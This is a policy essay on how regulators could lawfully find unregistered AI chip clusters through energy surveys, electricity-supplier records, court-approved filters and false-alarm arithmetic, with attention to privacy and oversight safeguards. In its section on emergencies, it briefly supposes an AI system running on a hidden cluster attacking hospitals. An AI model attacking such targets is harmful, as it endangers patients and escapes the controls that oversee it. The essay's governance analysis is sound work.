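The case leaves open whether the government may ask such questions, because the parties settled before a final ruling and the judge's main concern was the emergency shortcut. An agency that wants to count AI chips quickly should plan the survey before it needs the answers, because the ordinary process takes months and the agency may lose the data if its claim of emergency is weak.

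The EIA has been more cautious with data centres. In 2026, it began voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia. It identified 196 companies for the pilots, which cover topics including electricity use, cooling and computing equipment. The agency intends to follow them with a compulsory national survey, which it still appeared to be planning in early December 2026.

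#### The agency's list

An agency can survey only the companies it knows about. Someone had to find the names of 82 miners and 196 data-centre companies before the EIA could contact them. Companies that have advertised for customers, applied for permits or joined a trade association are easy to find, but a shell company that runs 5,000 chips in an unmarked warehouse will not receive a questionnaire and breaks no rule by not responding.

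The agency could improve its list with other organisations' records. An electricity supplier could provide the addresses of its largest customers, or a chip distributor could name its buyers. The survey might then reach the warehouse, but only because a supplier had identified it. The agency would also need the power to demand those records, which raises the same questions about relevance and privacy as any other demand.

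Even if the operator answered, the regulator might not learn its name. The EIA collects some answers under a law that restricts them to statistical use and makes unauthorized disclosure a crime. This encourages honest answers but prevents the EIA from identifying anyone to a regulator. For other surveys, the EIA may share a company's answers with agencies that use them for regulation or law enforcement. Those answers could identify the operator, but companies with something to hide would have more reason to lie.

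A strictly confidential survey could still show whether a search was worth starting. Suppose distributors had delivered 50,000 AI chips in a country, and operators reported only 45,000 in use. The other 5,000 might be in a hidden cluster, but they might also be in storage, broken, sold abroad or spread among small businesses that the agency did not survey. The regulator would know there was a gap to explain, and could then ask the distributors which customers had bought the chips.

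## What would a lawful demand to find an unregistered cluster look like?

Suppose a country requires anyone who operates a cluster with a total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million to register it. About 760 H100s would reach that threshold and draw roughly 1 megawatt, including cooling. Suppose also that sales records show that 5,000 H100s arrived in one region and that no registered cluster contains them. The region's electricity supplier has 2,000 business customers that draw at least 1 megawatt and are not on the register. The regulator wants to know whether any of them has the chips.

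No country appears to have a law authorising such a demand. The American Public Power Association describes a Texas rule that makes qualifying cryptocurrency mines register with the state or risk penalties of up to $25,000 per violation per day, but the rule is meant to help manage the electricity grid. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes a US Senate bill that would make data centres disclose their electricity and water use, but only if they need at least 25 megawatts.

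### The duty and the grounds for suspicion

The demand should begin with the underlying duty and the facts that suggest a breach. It might read:

> Section 4 of the Compute Registration Act requires the operator of a cluster above 12 million TPP to register it within 30 days. Between January and June 2026, distributors delivered 5,000 H100 chips to warehouses in this region. No registered cluster contains them. The companies that bought them have dissolved, and their former directors have not answered the regulator's questions.

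The last sentence shows that the regulator has already tried better sources, as the American test for a John Doe summons would require. In this example, the requirement keeps 2,000 businesses out of an inquiry that one distributor's invoice might resolve.

The regulator should also rule out innocent explanations, such as buyers having returned, exported or stored the chips. In its manual, the IRS tells staff to finish their general research before they apply to a court. By then they should have identified a specific compliance problem and be ready to investigate the people whose names they receive.

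The sales records also limit how many hidden clusters the regulator can expect to find:

5,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 6.6

On their own, the missing chips could therefore form at most six clusters above the threshold, but operators could build more by combining some of them with older hardware. Rahman warns that newer training methods make such combinations more practical, which would let an operator pass a threshold with chips that no register covers.

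### Defining and counting the group

The regulator then has to describe the customers it is interested in:

> This demand covers each business customer whose electricity use at a single site averaged at least 1 megawatt in every month from July to September 2026, excluding the registered sites listed in the annex.

The supplier can find these customers in its billing system, so they form an ascertainable group. The definition leaves out households and covers only the months after the chips arrived.

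The 1-megawatt figure works for H100s but would soon become too high for newer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a cluster just above the TPP threshold would draw about 0.6 megawatts with chips one year newer and 0.4 with chips two years newer. The regulator could lower the figure, but a lower figure would bring in many more businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a 0.1-megawatt site would resemble millions of ordinary commercial customers in the United States.

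The regulator should first order the supplier to preserve its records for these months. It can then ask, without requesting names, how many customers fit the definition, how many use nearly as much electricity at night as during the day, and how many began drawing this much power after January 2026. If 900 of the 2,000 have a steady load, then a steady load is a poor way to pick out a cluster.

A count exposes almost nobody, so the law could reasonably let the regulator ask for one without a judge's approval. The main risk comes from very small counts. "One new site with a steady load" could identify a company in a small town, so the supplier should report any count below five as "fewer than five".

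### Why most flagged sites would be innocent

Next, the supplier filters its own records for steady loads that began after the chips arrived. The regulator never sees the records of customers the filter does not flag. A judge should approve the filter first, because the supplier would be searching 2,000 customers' records on the government's behalf.

Suppose that three of the 2,000 sites are hidden clusters, and that the filter flags 95 per cent of hidden clusters and 1 per cent of other sites. On average, the result would be:

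hidden clusters flagged = 3 × 0.95 = 2.85

other sites flagged = 1,997 × 0.01 ≈ 19.97

share of flagged sites that are hidden clusters = 2.85 ÷ (2.85 + 19.97) ≈ 12.5 per cent

The filter would flag about 23 sites, and only about one in eight would be a hidden cluster. Ordinary sites outnumber hidden clusters 666 to one, so even a 1 per cent error rate produces far more false alarms than clusters. If all six possible clusters existed, the share would still be less than one in four.

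The assumed error rates are probably optimistic. Kimpson and colleagues reported similar ones, but only in simulations and for telling training apart from other AI work, not from cold stores and hospitals. A filter that uses ordinary electricity records would probably flag more innocent sites. The table changes only the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Innocent sites flagged | All sites flagged | Share that are hidden clusters |
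|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 5 | About 3 in 5 |
| 1% | 20 | 23 | About 1 in 8 |
| 5% | 100 | 103 | About 1 in 36 |
| 10% | 200 | 203 | About 1 in 71 |

With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the regulator would learn the names of 100 innocent businesses to find about three clusters, so being on the list would be little reason to suspect a company. Catching every hidden cluster instead of 95 per cent of them would barely change the odds that a listed company had one. The regulator should therefore focus on reducing false alarms, even if it occasionally misses a cluster as a result.

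The regulator can measure the filter's false-alarm rate before anyone hands over a name. The supplier could run the filter on sites whose business is public knowledge, such as hospitals, supermarkets and paper mills. If it flagged none of 300 such sites, the regulator could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate for sites like these was below 1 per cent. A filter with a 1 per cent rate would pass that test only about one time in 20 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

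The court order should fix the filter in advance, because an agency that can adjust it freely may keep lowering the threshold. This happened in the Sacramento electricity supplier's search for cannabis growers. According to Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025), the monthly use that the supplier treated as suspicious fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. One of the supplier's analysts admitted that their own use had been 3,500 the month before. Analysts also cited residents' Asian ethnicity as a reason for suspicion. AsAmNews' *Judge rules police can't use electricity data to hunt pot grows* (2025) reports that one man the police targeted had high bills because of medical equipment.

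The order should also cap the number of flagged sites at 40, because a filter that worked as promised would almost never flag more than that out of the 2,000. If it did flag more, the supplier would report only the number, and the regulator would have to go back to the judge.

### Names, then questions

If the filter flags 40 sites or fewer, the supplier gives the regulator each customer's name, the address of the site and the date the supply began. The regulator does not need bank details or hourly readings to write to these customers. The order has already fixed the rule for choosing them, so no official decides whose identity to reveal. Letting officials decide this was one of the concerns about the three steps in *Chatrie*.

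A court might still doubt that a one-in-eight chance justifies disclosing a name. The IRS manual gives 50 per cent non-compliance as a guide figure and treats 6 per cent as too low. The flagged sites would fall well short of the guide figure, and the original 2,000 sites, at 0.15 per cent, would be far below even 6 per cent.

The regulator could reply that 5,000 missing chips are a specific suspicious event, like the decaying banknotes in *Bisceglia*. But the bank in that case had certainly received the notes, whereas this supplier may not serve whoever has the chips. Lawmakers who want to allow such demands should therefore authorize them explicitly instead of relying on the tax test. A one-in-eight chance seems enough to justify demanding a name and asking a polite question, but not searching the premises or making a public accusation.

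The regulator can then write to the 23 customers:

> Does this site contain AI chips with a combined TPP above 12 million? If so, who operates them? If not, what does the site mainly use electricity for, and what document can you provide to show this?

The letter should explain how the regulator found the recipient and how the recipient can challenge the questions. An innocent recipient, such as a cold store, could reply with its food storage licence. The operator of an unregistered cluster would have to admit the breach, refuse to answer or lie, and the law should penalise refusing and lying. The regulator should send all the letters on the same day and be ready to seek an inspection warrant quickly, because an operator could start moving its chips once it receives a letter.

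The answers could be more informative than the filter. Suppose 18 of the 20 innocent companies send evidence that the regulator can check, and no hidden operator does. About five sites would remain, and nearly three of them would be hidden clusters. The regulator would then have a much better case for inspecting those five.

If all 23 had good explanations, the regulator should close the inquiry, but it could not conclude that the region had no hidden clusters. The filter has about a 14 per cent chance of missing at least one of three clusters. The chips might also be in another region or running on their owner's generators.

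### Does a judge who hears one side make a difference?

The example relies on a judge who hears only from the regulator. Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which considers secret US applications for national security surveillance, also decide without hearing from the people affected. The court doesn't deal with AI regulation, but detailed figures on how its hearings work are available.

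The U.S. Department of Justice's (2026) annual report to Congress says that the government filed 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025, and that the court approved all of them, modifying eight. But the government must normally show the court a draft at least seven days before filing, and may change or withdraw it if the judges object. The report's count of 257 proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches is therefore more revealing. The court granted 157 of them, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so it modified or denied, at least in part, about 39 per cent.

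According to The Washington Times (2018), the court rejected only 21 applications in roughly its first 40 years, then 26 in full in 2017 alone. Some of that increase may reflect the newer way of counting.

These figures suggest that judges who hear only one side often narrow a request but seldom refuse it, as happened with the Kraken summons. They are less able to notice what the government leaves out. The court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in them.

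A hearing need not delay regulators for long, since the IRS received permission for the Coinbase summons in 13 days. A judge can also ask how many innocent companies the filter will flag even if, as regulators may object, few judges understand compute clusters.

Requiring prior approval does little if the agency can get the same records another way. In 2025, the FBI made 29,203 requests through national security letters, which can obtain certain telephone, bank and credit records without a judge's approval. It made only three applications to the surveillance court for business records. The comparison is rough because the two powers cover different records. But a law that required approval for demands about unnamed people would also have to prevent the agency from getting the same names through easier procedures.

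A court order also protects the electricity supplier. In the Sacramento case, the *Judgment* (2026) granted relief against the supplier and its chief executive but not against the city whose police had asked for the data. A supplier that agrees to an informal request may therefore bear the legal risk itself.

### An advocate for the absent customers

A court could appoint an independent lawyer to argue for the 2,000 customers, who do not know about the hearing. Since 2015, the US surveillance court has had to appoint an outside adviser when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds this inappropriate. Each year, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must publish the number and names of the advisers and how often the court decided against appointing one. When police in Queensland, Australia, apply for a surveillance warrant, a public interest monitor can question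 them and make arguments.

Such advocates can change the outcome. In 2018, the surveillance court appointed outside lawyers to examine how the FBI searched foreign intelligence data for information about Americans. The lawyers argued that the FBI was not properly recording or justifying these searches, and the court largely agreed. An appeals court upheld its ruling on record-keeping in 2019, and the FBI had to change its procedures.

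An advocate adds cost and delay, and has no client who can explain the facts. In the example, the advocate would not know which customers were cold stores. But they could ask how the regulator had tested the filter, propose a lower maximum and point out that the missing chips might have left the region. In the Coinbase case, similar objections emerged only after the company resisted. Paying one lawyer for a few days should cost less than 20 innocent companies each hiring their own. The court could skip the advocate when a regulator only wants a count.

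### Notice and preservation

The regulator has good reason not to warn customers before the filter runs, because a hidden operator could move its chips or change its pattern of use. But customers may then learn of the demand too late to contest it, as James Harper did.

A deadline for notifying customers would reduce that danger. US bank privacy law lets a court delay notice to a customer for up to 90 days at a time, and an AI law could do the same. By the deadline, the regulator would have to notify every customer it had identified, including any it decided not to question, unless a judge granted an extension. For the other 1,977 customers, a public statement after the investigation would be enough, since individual letters could cause more alarm than the search.

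Preserving records reduces the harm from these delays, as it did in the Shopify case, but it makes the supplier keep data it might otherwise delete, which hackers could steal and other agencies might ask for. The preservation order should therefore cover only the months and types of record in the demand, leave the data with the supplier and expire on a fixed date. Preservation does not stop anyone from moving hardware, so the regulator must still act quickly once it sends its letters.

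### Reuse, deletion and trade secrets

A list of businesses with unusual electricity use could interest tax inspectors, the police and immigration officials. Without limits, a demand that a judge approved to find AI chips could become a general source of leads. Such reuse can be common, as the FBI's use of foreign intelligence data shows. One foreign surveillance programme can target only foreigners abroad, but it also collects their communications with Americans. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports that the FBI's searches for Americans in this data reached 7,413.

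An absolute ban on reuse would be hard to defend if a regulator looking for chips found evidence of a planned bombing. The law could require the regulator to get a judge's permission before passing on evidence of serious crimes, and to record each disclosure. The law should not let another agency search the whole list for its own purposes.

The regulator no longer needs most of a company's records once it has cleared that company. Deleting them is practical; the US energy statistics agency agreed to destroy the answers to its cryptocurrency survey. But deleting everything immediately could leave the company unable to prove that the regulator had treated it unfairly, and the same cold store might receive another letter next year. The court could keep a sealed copy for a limited period, and the supplier could keep a list of cleared sites to leave out of later searches.

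Some of the information is also commercially sensitive. A factory's electricity readings may show when it increased production, and the supplier could learn from the annex of registered sites where AI companies operate. The annex should therefore list only addresses, without operators' names or chip counts, and the regulator's staff should face penalties for leaks.

Too much secrecy would make it harder for the public to spot mistakes or learn about large data centres nearby. The Senate bill that King & Spalding describes would make large sites' electricity and water use public and override private confidentiality agreements that block required disclosures. Lawmakers can make basic facts about data centres public while keeping evidence from an investigation confidential.

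### Who pays, and what should the public know?

The regulator should reimburse the electricity supplier, which has done nothing wrong but must assign staff to run the filter. US tax law already requires the government to reimburse many third parties for the cost of finding and copying records. Taxpayers may resent paying a profitable company, and the company might inflate its bill. Fixed hourly rates would limit overbilling, and having to pay would give the regulator a reason to keep its requests small. An operator answering questions about its own cluster should pay its own costs.

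Each year, the regulator should publish how many demands it made, how many customers' records suppliers searched, how many names it received and how many hidden clusters it found. In the example, the report would show 2,000 records searched, about 23 names received and perhaps three clusters found. If later reports showed hundreds of names and no clusters, legislators would have good reason to change the filter or withdraw the power. The regulator should also report how often judges changed its draft applications, because a count of final applications could leave out most of their objections.

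Publishing these figures could warn operators that the regulator uses electricity records. An annual report published after the investigations closed would reveal little about any current search. The regulator could also give small numbers as ranges, as the Justice Department does for electronic surveillance. For 2025, the department reported only that the court's orders targeted between 500 and 999 people.

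### Emergencies

Sometimes the regulator could not wait for a hearing. If it had strong evidence that an AI system running on one of the hidden clusters was attacking hospitals, it might need the supplier's records within hours.

US surveillance law lets the attorney general authorize emergency surveillance without court approval, but the government must apply for it within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally cannot use what it has learned as evidence. In the United Kingdom, a judge must review an urgent interception warrant within three working days and can order officials to destroy any material collected if the warrant was unjustified.

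If a judge rejects an emergency request after the supplier has answered it, officials will still know the name they were given. An agency may also be tempted to call every search urgent. Emergency requests attract impostors too. In 2021, Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who had forged urgent requests from the police. The supplier should therefore call the regulator back on a known number before it releases anything. A senior official should approve each request in writing, and the regulator should publish how many requests it makes and how many the judge later rejects.

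The regulator should have to show that waiting for a judge would probably lead to death, serious injury or major damage. An operator's failure to register 760 chips would not meet that test.
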